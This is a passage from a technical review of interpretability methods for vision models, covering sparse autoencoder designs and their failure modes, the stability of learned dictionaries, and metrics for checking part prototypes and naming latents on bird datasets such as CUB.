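TopK avoids the shrinkage by keeping the K largest activations unchanged, as in the table, but it gives every embedding the same number of latents, whether the image shows plain sky or a patterned wing. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of embeddings, so a complicated one can use more than K latents and a simple one fewer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their strength. In the table's example, a threshold of 0.5 on every latent would give the same result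 as TopK.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries. The first small group of latents is trained to reconstruct the embedding on its own, and so is each larger group, which includes all the earlier ones. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts and the later ones to represent detail.

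Under any of these rules, some latents may stop firing altogether. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which uses BatchTopK on CLIP, describes an auxiliary reconstruction loss that brings such dead latents back into use. *Sparse but Not Simpler* used a similar loss, but 85.9% of its latents were still unused at block 11.

### Dictionary size and training images

PatchSAE has 64 latents for every number in the embedding. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which works with the newer encoder DINOv3, uses 16 per number for patches and four for the classification token. Reconstruction quality is little help in choosing a dictionary size. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, quadrupling the dictionary raised the explained variance from 99.25% to 99.26%, while doubling the number of active latents raised it to 99.49%. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, based on tests against human labels.

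The training images determine which concepts an SAE learns to represent. With a limited number of latents, an SAE trained on general photographs reduces its error more by representing dogs and sky than by separating two kinds of wing bar. Training on bird photographs should favour finer distinctions, but far fewer bird photographs are available. *From Activation to Intervention* trained an SAE on 25 million patch presentations from CUB. The whole dataset contains only about 3 million patches at that resolution, so training used each patch at least eight times on average.

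Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE only on ImageNet and found that a latent activated on the same concept in other datasets if the concept occurred there. When the concept was absent, the latent's average activation was low, or the images that activated it had nothing obvious in common.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* attributes three common failures to the pressure for sparsity. The first, splitting, breaks one concept into several narrower latents. For example, an SAE might split red wings into one latent for perched birds, one for birds in flight and one for birds seen from behind. If 60 photographs show a red wing and each latent activates on 20 of them, each can have perfect precision but a recall of 0.33.

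Klotz and colleagues give an example of the opposite pattern. A sparse autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Both latents are active on every striped belly, so recall is high, but precision is poor because the stripe latent is also active on striped wings and the belly latent on plain bellies.

Absorption makes a general latent fail to fire on some images that show its concept. For example, a "yellow belly" latent might fire on every yellow-bellied species except the goldfinch, because a separate goldfinch latent already includes the yellow belly in its direction. Training favours this because it lowers the total activation needed to rebuild the embedding. Let w₁ be the direction for a yellow belly and w₂ the direction for everything else about a goldfinch, at right angles and each of length 1, so that a goldfinch's embedding is w₁ + w₂.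 Two separate latents rebuild it exactly with activations of 1 each, a total of 2, while a single latent that points along w₁ + w₂ does so with an activation of 1.41.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general result that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. It also reports that in tests of language-model latents for the first letter of a word, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity.

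Composition merges concepts that occur together. If nearly every hooked beak in the training photographs belongs to a seabird with long, narrow wings, using one latent for the combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two. Someone looking at the images that activate this latent most strongly could reasonably name it "hooked beak", but it would not activate as that name implies on a hawk, which has the beak without the wings.

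### Why reconstruction cannot pick the right dictionary

Splitting and absorption are hard to detect from the loss because the faulty dictionaries rebuild the embeddings just as well. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a precise model of splitting. One SAE has a latent with direction d and activation z. Another SAE replaces it with several latents that have the same direction and divide up the inputs on which the original fires. On each of those inputs, exactly one replacement fires and contributes the same vector, z × d, so the two SAEs have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active latents. With absorption, the SAE whose "yellow belly" latent fails to fire on some images of yellow bellies scores better on sparsity.

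The data do not determine a single dictionary, which is called non-identifiability. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give conditions under which they would. They assume that every embedding is exactly a sum of at most K directions from some true dictionary, and that the inputs include a rich enough variety of every combination of K concepts. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size can then rebuild all the embeddings with at most K active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents for some inputs.

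This theorem does not apply to a split dictionary, because a split dictionary is larger than the true one. The assumption about combinations is also doubtful for birds, since a set of species covers only a few of the possible combinations of beak, wing and colour. Peng and colleagues have a second theorem that allows for hierarchies, in which a specific concept implies a general one. Under that theorem, a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

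Researchers found instances of this in SAEs trained on text embeddings from two models. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. These results weaken the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, but the researchers did not test images.

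### Whether training runs agree

If the data allow many dictionaries, two training runs may produce different ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this on several image encoders by training each SAE four times on the same data with different random seeds. They paired the latents of two runs so that the directions matched as closely as possible overall, then averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. Identical dictionaries would score 1. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 latents. The last two rows show forms of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older way to learn dictionaries.

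| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

Fel, Lubana and colleagues take an average score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish that, since it would be the same if every latent had a mediocre match. In either case, a latent named "red wing" might have no close counterpart in the next run.

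Their remedy restricts where a direction can point. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real embeddings, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Averaging over every embedding would be too expensive, so they summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version in the table adds a small correction:

D = W C + Λ

D is the dictionary, C holds the cluster centres, W holds the weights, and Λ is a correction with a fixed maximum size. The relaxed version explained nearly as much variance as TopK.

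It also did better on a test with known answers. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object had a latent that was active when that object appeared. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 81.4% for TopK. The collages are much simpler than photographs of birds, where the parts overlap and the attributes depend on one another.

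The agreement score has not held up as well. In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung pointed out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the archetypal runs had started from the same dictionary, because each run used the same cluster centres and W began as a copy of them. The agreement could therefore be left over from the start of training. To test this, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary, using DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit photographs and the demonstration code that accompanied *Archetypal SAE*.

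On the table's scale, the TopK SAE scored about 0.57 with random starts and 0.93 with the shared start. The archetypal SAE, also with a shared start, scored 0.76. Brzozowski and Chung then gave the archetypal SAE random starts in a small language model, Pythia-160m. Its runs moved towards each other about half as fast as TopK's. The image experiment covered a single class and they did not vary the settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. But the 0.93 in *Archetypal SAE* is not evidence that independent runs find the same concepts. The criticism does not affect the collage results.

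Other remedies change the training. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung tie each latent's encoder weights more closely to its direction, and found that runs on the language model Gemma 2 2B agreed better throughout training. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello give a theoretical account of why runs differ, and report that small changes to a TopK SAE improve its stability and reconstruction.

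Latents also differ in how reliably they recur across runs, which an average does not show. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that most latents in SAEs trained on language models recur from run to run, but a smaller set does not, and more training did not remove that set. On a model with random weights, the share that recurred fell sharply. Some latents that did not recur still received plausible descriptions, so a plausible description does not show that another run would find the same concept.

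Stability also depends on how many latents are active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Anyone who plans to rely on a "red wing" latent can train a few more SAEs from different random initializations and see whether it reappears. A latent that reappears may still combine several concepts, because the same concepts occur together in the training data each time.

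### Concepts that need more than one direction

The decoder gives each concept a fixed direction and can only vary its strength. This suits concepts that are either present or absent, such as a red wing, better than properties that vary in kind, such as the angle of a curve or the colour of a belly. *Into the Rabbit Hull* examines whether DINOv2 represents concepts this way. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that many of the dictionary's directions cluster together more than random ones would, whereas nearly independent concepts should be spread far apart. Some pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. Three latents, which encode whether a vector comes from the left, right or bottom of the image, are active across the entire dataset, although latents are expected to be active only rarely.

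Part of the clustering may come from the archetypal SAE that Fel, Wang and colleagues used, which keeps every direction among the real embeddings. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal dictionary had a stable rank of 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK. Stable rank is roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors spreads across, so the archetypal constraint alone is associated with a far more concentrated dictionary.

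They propose that concepts are regions around typical examples, or archetypes. A rabbit's embedding would be the sum of several mixtures of archetypes, one placing it among animals, one among colours and one among textures. This matches how a transformer works, since each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the network adds the heads' outputs together. As evidence, which they call preliminary, they rebuilt an image's patch vectors from about ten archetypes with lower error than the SAE. The comparison is uneven, because they fitted the archetypes to each image separately while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. If the proposal is right, a single layer's embeddings cannot reveal the separate mixtures, because different sets of regions can add up to the same whole.

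Two papers from 2026 describe such concepts as manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes in the embedding space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE could represent a manifold. A small group of latents could span the whole shape and fire together on every example, or each latent could cover one part of it, like a tile. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, all five types of SAE they trained produced a muddled version of this tiling, with many overlapping latents for concepts such as years and days of the week. They suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between runs, since a curve can be divided into tiles in many equally good ways.

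In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found the same fragmentation in InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known neurons for curves. Individual neurons and SAE latents respond to a narrow range of orientations. Their alternative, the block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of active latents. The length of a block's activation vector measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety of the concept it is. One block covered curves of every orientation.

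They first tested the method on artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. The artificial data satisfy the method's assumption, so this result shows that the method works when the assumption is true. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the most compact description of the embeddings, measured by the total bits needed for the dictionary, the activations and the remaining error. Even when allowed 16 dimensions each, blocks used about three on average.

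To compare blocks with something measurable, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving artificial sun and searched for blocks that varied with the lighting. One block tracked scene brightness at every height of the sun, and another tracked the amount of shadow, whichever object was in view. They also picked the best single block or latent for detecting each ImageNet class, and blocks had higher F1 scores than latents at every sparsity level. They did not test attributes like those in CUB. If a model represents belly colour in one block, that block would correspond to CUB's question about belly colour, and each answer would correspond to a region inside the block.

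## Checking whether prototypes land on the same named part

Chen and colleagues judged ProtoPNet's prototypes by looking at the patches nearest to them. CUB's 15 part locations allow a more systematic check. If a prototype stands for a bird's wing, its best match in each picture should lie on a wing. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) bases two scores on this idea, consistency and stability.

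### A box around the peak

The procedure starts with one prototype and one test photograph. Huang and colleagues enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph, find its highest point and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it. They then record which of the 15 part locations fall inside the box, as a list of 15 ones and zeros, o(x). They do this for all n test photographs of the prototype's own class and take the average:

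a = (1/n) Σ o(x)

Each number in a is the share of photographs in which that part fell inside the box. The prototype counts as consistent if the largest of the 15 numbers is at least 0.8. The network's score is the share of its prototypes that pass:

consistency = (number of prototypes with max(a) ≥ 0.8) / (number of prototypes)

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs, which is close to the average in CUB. One prototype's box contains the forehead in 25 photographs, the crown in 23 and the beak in 20. The shares are 0.83, 0.77 and 0.67, so the prototype is consistent because of the forehead. Another prototype's box contains a wing in 12 photographs, the belly in 10 and a leg in 8. Its largest share is 0.40, so it fails. To pass, a prototype needs some part to appear in at least 24 of the 30 boxes, so a single photograph can decide the result. If 600 of a network's 2,000 prototypes pass,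 the network scores 30%.

The stability score measures whether the box still contains the same parts after Huang and colleagues add noise ξ to the photograph:

stability = average over prototypes of the share of photographs with o(x) = o(x + ξ)

The main results use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. All 15 entries have to match, so a box that shifts slightly and takes in one more part counts as a change. But a prototype that peaks in the sky both before and after the noise has a list of zeros each time, so the formula counts it as stable. Stability is therefore not very informative for a prototype that isn't consistent.

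### Results on convolutional networks

Huang and colleagues trained each design on five convolutional encoders from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each design on CUB. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another.

| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
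| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4% | 53.5–64.7% | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

On every encoder, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed. The albatross heads and warbler wing stripes that Chen and colleagues described were not typical of the network, though they may well be real. ProtoTree's low scores need more caution because the definition assumes that each prototype belongs to one class. ProtoTree and ProtoPool share prototypes among classes, so someone has to decide which photographs to test them on.

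Huang and colleagues changed ProtoPNet so that each prototype contributes only to its own class, because the original design penalises a wing prototype for matching the nearly identical wing of another species. This raised consistency by 6 to 15 points, depending on the encoder. The gain helps to explain the failures, since pressure to tell species apart can evidently pull a prototype away from the part it would otherwise represent. A second change, which makes the last layers preserve the spatial layout of earlier ones, added another 2 to 6 points.

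Huang and colleagues also reported that consistency rises with accuracy. Among designs using the same encoder, the more accurate ones generally had higher consistency scores. Within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes were easier to classify, and consistency increased during training. They took this to mean that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. However, later results don't support using accuracy as a sign of consistency.

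### Scores since 2025

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, retrained several of these designs on vision transformers. On the larger of two DINOv2 encoders, ProtoPNet classified about 88% of the birds correctly, well above its earlier results, but only about 1% of its prototypes were consistent. In the examples they show, its similarity maps peaked mostly outside the bird, probably because a transformer's background patches also carry information about the bird, so the classifier doesn't need the right location. The same network scored 64% to 68% on stability, so that score alone is little evidence that prototypes land on the same part.

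Their own method clusters the patches of each species into a few parts and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. Before they adjusted the encoder, the method reached 78.0% accuracy and 63.7% consistency. Adjusting the encoder for classification alone raised accuracy to 90.8% but lowered consistency to 55.6%. Adding a loss that ties each patch to its assigned prototype raised consistency to 66.4% and barely changed accuracy. Carretero and colleagues also found that consistency can change much more than accuracy. When they removed the competition between channels and the use of each channel's highest value from OPAL, accuracy fell by 0.6 points and consistency by 10.2.

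The next table lists the best recent scores on CUB, with a few others for comparison. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) introduces IsoPartFormer, which divides every bird into the same six regions, learned without part labels, and compares each region with a prototype for each species.

| Reported by | Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues' model, 3 prototypes per class | 67.8% | 71.4% |
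| Zhu and colleagues | TesNet, 5 per class | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | their own, 5 per class | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| Carretero and colleagues | LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| Carretero and colleagues | OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% |
| Carretero and colleagues | PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Tomczyk and colleagues | IsoPartFormer | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| Tomczyk and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues' method | 63.0% | 79.3% |
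| Tomczyk and colleagues | ProtoPNet | 2.5% | 54.6% |

None of these consistency scores exceeds the 72.0% that Huang and colleagues had already reported, but reported stability has risen from a best of 72.1% to 93.4%. Neither comparison is reliable, because the studies use the same formula but differ in many other ways.

Changing only the encoder can change the result drastically, as ProtoPNet's scores show. Carretero and colleagues took some scores from earlier publications and computed the rest. Their figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match Huang and colleagues' results for ResNet-152, while OPAL used ConvNeXt-Tiny. They also point out that LucidPPN was trained with PDiscoNet's part outlines, which may explain its high consistency. PIP-Net scores high on stability, but it trains on pairs of altered copies of each image, which rewards something close to what the stability score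 measures.

The papers also score different things. IsoPartFormer's regions are the same for all species, so a high score mostly shows that it divides up birds reliably. It also crops each picture to the bird and enlarges it to 448 pixels a side, so a box of fixed pixel size covers a quarter as much of the picture as it would at 224 pixels. *Tell me why* (2025) applied the scores to a different dataset, the computer-generated FunnyBirds, because its part annotations are exact.

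A model can also get a high consistency score by repeating prototypes, since three copies of one head prototype would all pass the test. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the boxes of a class's prototypes overlap in the same picture. For Huang and colleagues' model with three prototypes per class, the average intersection over union was 0.74, so the three usually marked nearly the same place. Zhu and colleagues' own model, with five prototypes per class, had an overlap of only about 0.06 at almost the same consistency. A consistency score is therefore more informative when reported with a measure of overlap.

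### Purity: the ten best matches

Nauta and colleagues introduced a different check with PIP-Net. For each prototype, they take the ten images with the highest similarity scores and examine a 32-by-32-pixel patch in each. Purity is the share of these patches that contain the annotated centre of the body part found most often. If that part is the beak and its centre lies in eight patches, purity is 0.8. The network's score is the average purity of all the prototypes it uses.

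| Network | Encoder | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

ProtoPShare is a version of ProtoPNet that merges similar prototypes. On the same type of encoder, which is the fairest comparison, PIP-Net leads ProtoPNet by 0.19. Switching PIP-Net to ConvNeXt adds another 0.28, so the encoder contributes more to its total lead than the design does. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ResNets preserve location poorly in their last layers.

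PIP-Net first learns to match pairs of altered images, without species labels. After this stage, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt had a purity of 0.60, already higher than any of the older networks reached on ResNet, and many of its prototypes followed a single part. Training on species labels then raised purity to 0.93.

PIP-Net's purity of 0.93 and the 49.8% consistency in Carretero and colleagues' table can both be correct, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose a prototype's ten best matches all show a beak, but its peak lands on the beak in only 70% of a species' test photographs. Its purity is 1, but it fails the consistency test. Purity is similar to precision computed only on the strongest activations, so it doesn't cover the weaker matches that users also see in explanations. It is stricter about location, however, because its patch covers 2% of a 224-pixel image, about a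 fifth of the area of Huang and colleagues' box.

Nauta and colleagues repeated the test on PartImageNet, a set of general photographs with outlined object parts, and again found a purity of 92%. This time they counted every patch where a prototype's presence score was above 0.5, instead of limiting the test to ten images. They also loosened the location requirement, so a patch only had to overlap the part's outline.

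Purity can also guide repairs. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) selects the ten prototypes with the most dissimilar groups of patches and has users split any they find inconsistent into two concepts. The method checks purity on CUB, where part locations are available, but relies on users' judgements because consistency in natural photographs is partly subjective.

### A comparison with 22 metrics

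*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all with a ResNet-50 encoder. Its software library, QuanProto, contains 22 metrics, 13 of them new to this field. The study used the bird dataset CUB, a dataset of car models, and animal photographs from NICO, with different backgrounds for training and testing. It also used Animals with Attributes 2, where the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes of each animal.

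Most of the metrics need no human labels for parts. They measure, for instance, whether prototypes peak in different places, whether small changes to the image move the peaks, and how many prototypes a classifier uses. PIP-Net did best overall on these metrics and was the most accurate network on all four datasets. These results show that its prototypes are few, distinct and fairly stable, but prototypes can be all three without matching anything a person would name.

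Four metrics are relevant to whether prototypes match named parts. Schlinge and colleagues could compute them only on CUB, the only one of the four datasets with both part locations and object outlines. Three of the metrics compare a prototype's highlighted pixels with the bird's outline. The highlighted area covered about a tenth of the bird on average, which is at least the right scale for a part. ProtoPool's prototypes fell on the background most often and ProtoPNet's least often. Pruning ProtoPNet's supposed background prototypes, as Chen and colleagues had recommended, barely changed these scores.

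The fourth metric is an altered version of consistency. Schlinge and colleagues found it generally low for all the networks, with PIP-Net slightly better, and concluded that prototypes tend to represent several parts instead of one. The score alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a prototype that represented one part perfectly would also score low. Huang and colleagues take the largest of the 15 part shares, while the altered version averages them. A prototype whose box always contained only the tail would average 1/15, or about 7%, while one whose box always contained five neighbouring parts of the head would average 33%.

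The researchers' inspection of the images supports the conclusion better. They could often guess what a prototype meant from a single picture, but the nearest training patch then showed something else. The problem was worst on Animals with Attributes 2, where they could hardly guess concepts such as a zebra's stripes. That dataset has attribute labels, but the researchers used them as targets for the networks to predict and did not check whether any one prototype matched an attribute.

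Their networks were also weaker than the originals. Accuracy on CUB was between 67% and 74%, and PIP-Net used a 7 by 7 grid instead of about 28 by 28. Each cell of the coarser grid represents a square 32 pixels wide, which makes it harder for a prototype to isolate a small part. The study shows how these designs behave under one shared set-up and may understate how well PIP-Net can localise parts.

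### From a part to an attribute

A box of 72 by 72 pixels covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Seven of CUB's 15 parts are on or next to the head (the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and two eyes), so a box near the head will often contain several of them. The prototype in the worked example passed because of the forehead, but the crown was in the box almost as often. The score therefore supports the name "head" but gives little reason to prefer "forehead". Purity uses a smaller patch, which narrows the choice but can still include more than one part of a small bird's head.

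The test also measures where a prototype responds most strongly, but not how strong that response is. Every similarity map has a highest point, even if nothing in the picture closely resembles the prototype. Consistency therefore shows only that the prototype's best match lies on the head when the picture contains a bird of the right species. The test doesn't check whether the prototype would respond just as strongly to a pebble or a flower, so it leaves the "only when" half of correspondence untested.

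Attributes are also hard to identify, because all the test photographs come from a single species. Suppose a prototype for the yellow warbler lands on the belly in 28 of 30 photographs. The count would be the same whether the prototype responded to the belly's colour, texture or rounded shape. To justify the name "yellow belly", someone would have to show that the response weakens on bellies of other colours, for example by changing the colour but not the shape. Even the name "belly" describes only where the response peaks, because the evidence credited to a part can come from pixels elsewhere in the image, as Tomczyk and colleagues demonstrate.

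A prototype must land on the right part to match a part label such as "wing" or an attribute tied to a part, such as "striped wing", though for the attribute this is not enough. A prototype for an attribute that isn't tied to a part doesn't need to land on the same part each time. Nauta and colleagues' "anything bright blue" prototype, for example, could land on a wing in one picture and a crown in the next. It would score badly on consistency and purity, although a person could name it easily and might find that the name fitted every time.

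## Naming and scoring autoencoder latents without human annotations

CUB's annotations cover only birds, whereas an SAE such as PatchSAE is trained on varied photographs and has tens of thousands of latents. Nobody has labelled images for most of what these latents might represent, so researchers have looked for ways to name them and score how clear they are without such labels. Most of these methods replace the annotators with a second model, so its mistakes affect the results.

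The simplest method names a latent after what its most strongly activating images share, and needs no second model. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does this for a latent whose top images show birds with a white throat and black eyes. The images don't show whether the latent responds to the throat, the eyes, the combination or something else the birds share. In a similar example from *From Activation to Intervention*, a latent's top images show pale tail feathers. The latent could be responding to the feathers' colour, the tail's pose or birds in flight.

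### Matching activations to a word list

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names neurons automatically, and because it needs only their activations, it also works for latents. It relies on CLIP, whose image and text encoders are trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The user supplies unlabelled images and a word list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every word, and the method picks the word whose scores best match the latent's activations across the images.

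The preferred measure of that match is soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI):

score = Σ log(1 + mᵢ(pᵢ − 1)) − λ log p̄

Here pᵢ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word, out of all words in the list, for image i. The weight mᵢ is the assumed chance that image i is an example of the latent's concept. It falls from 0.998 for the most strongly activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The last term, with λ = 1, lowers the score of words that suit many latents. To get p̄, Oikarinen and Weng multiply the terms 1 + mᵢ(pᵢ − 1) over the images for each latent, then average the products over all latents.

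Suppose a latent responds to red wings, and we have five photographs and a list of three words. All the numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Activation | m | p(red) | p(bird) | p(beak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird, perched | 10 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Blackbird, flying | 8 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Blackbird, from behind | 5 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
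| Gull | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

For "red", the three blackbirds contribute 0.307, 0.412 and 0.321, which multiply to 0.0406. The other two photographs contribute 1 each and change nothing.

| Word | Product for this latent | Average over all latents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.0406 | 0.010 | 1.40 |
| bird | 0.189 | 0.200 | −0.06 |
| beak | 0.00163 | 0.005 | −1.12 |

CLIP ranks "bird" as the most likely word for every photograph, but "bird" fits most latents here, so this latent is named "red". The list doesn't contain "red wing". If it didn't contain "red" either, the latent would be named "bird" or "beak", because the highest-scoring word always becomes the name. The product for "red" would also be the same if the sparrow and the gull had red wings. The name therefore gives little evidence of whether the latent is active whenever its concept is present.

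Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct name is its class. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, the method named 95.0% of neurons correctly with images from ImageNet and 46.2% with images from CIFAR-100, a set of small general pictures. With plain cosine similarity, the figures were 15.9% and 8.5%. Output neurons are an easy case because training ties each one to its class. For 500 random neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match.

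Using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, the method correctly named 22 of 59 neurons for bird species. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, though nobody could have confirmed those names by looking at the pictures.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), measured how interpretable a latent is by its winning word's score. The average for one SAE ranged from 0.154 to 0.220 depending on which CLIP-like model scored the images, so scores are comparable only when the same model produced them. They then replaced the less useful latents with units trained to agree with CLIP about chosen concepts. This raised the average from 0.154 to 0.244, but some of the gain was built in, because the score also measures agreement with a CLIP-like model.

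They also set individual latents to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Removing latents with below-average scores did about three to eleven times as much damage as removing those with above-average scores. An explanation that uses only the well-named latents could therefore leave out much of what the embedding contains.

### The word nearest to a latent's direction

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, do without the activations. If an SAE reconstructs the embeddings that CLIP compares with text, each latent's direction lies in the same space as the embeddings of words. The name is then the word v that maximises

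cos(d, T(v))

where d is the latent's direction and T(v) is CLIP's embedding of the word. This needs no images once the SAE is trained, but it doesn't work directly for an encoder without a matching text encoder, such as DINOv2.

With the same list of 20,000 words, this method produced names such as "turquoise", "striped" and "asleep". The images that most activated the "asleep" latent showed sleeping animals of different species. Rao and colleagues chose these examples from the latents with a high cosine. At low cosines, people found the top images less consistent, and some latents had no recognisable theme. A low cosine can therefore be a sign that a latent is incoherent, but it can also mean that the list has no good word for a coherent one.

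The name a latent gets depends heavily on the list of candidate names. Rao and colleagues found two latents that were both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each latent got the more specific name that suited it. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively. A user who read "prague" in an explanation would be unlikely to think of arches.

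Another test compared the latents' names with the labels in a dataset of scenes with annotated attributes, using those attributes as the word list. The intersection over union between the images activating a latent and those with the matching label was 18.3%. Searching for each attribute directly with CLIP gave 22.0%, so CLIP's own ability to identify the attributes was also limited.

Bird attributes are harder for both methods. A list of single words cannot include "striped belly", and anyone adding the phrase has to guess in advance that a latent might represent it. CLIP must then recognise striped bellies, and *From Activation to Intervention* cautions that CLIP may not identify fine-grained organisms accurately.

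### Scoring coherence without a name

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), avoid words altogether. Mateusz Pach, who also led the work on LucidPPN, and his co-authors measure whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) is

MS = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine between the two images' embeddings from a separate encoder, DINOv2. The activations ã are rescaled so that the latent's lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

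For the five photographs above, the rescaled activations are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0, so only the pairs of blackbirds count, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. If their similarities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the MS is 1.31 / 1.7, or 0.77. If the third blackbird is replaced with a red bus whose similarity to each remaining blackbird is 0.1, the MS falls to 0.48, although the latent may be a good detector of red. Latents for whole objects or scenes therefore tend to score higher than latents for attributes that different things share. Among the highest-scoring latents shown by Pach and colleagues, one responds to close-ups of koalas and another to hockey.

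In all five places tested in CLIP, the best neuron scored 0.01. When an SAE had no more latents than the layer had neurons, its best latent scored 0.57 to 0.73 with BatchTopK and 0.82 to 0.86 with a Matryoshka SAE. With 64 times as many latents, the best latent scored 1.00 in every case. Comparing only the best scores favors large dictionaries because they have more latents to choose from. A latent that activates on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

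Scores across the whole dictionary are more informative. At equal width, about 90% of latents in CLIP's last layer scored higher than the neurons. Scores rose further with four times as many latents, but at 64 times they were lower overall than at equal width. Allowing fewer active latents per image also raised scores, but the SAE explained only 31.3% of the variance with one active latent, compared with 66.8% with 20.

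Some of the gap between neurons and latents comes from the rescaling, which sets each one's lowest value to zero. A neuron is usually nonzero on every image, so after rescaling, a typical image still gets a moderate weight. This pulls the neuron's MS toward the average similarity of all pairs, even if its few strongest images match well. A latent is exactly zero on most images, so those images get no weight. An untrained SAE with the same sparsity would be a fairer baseline than the neurons.

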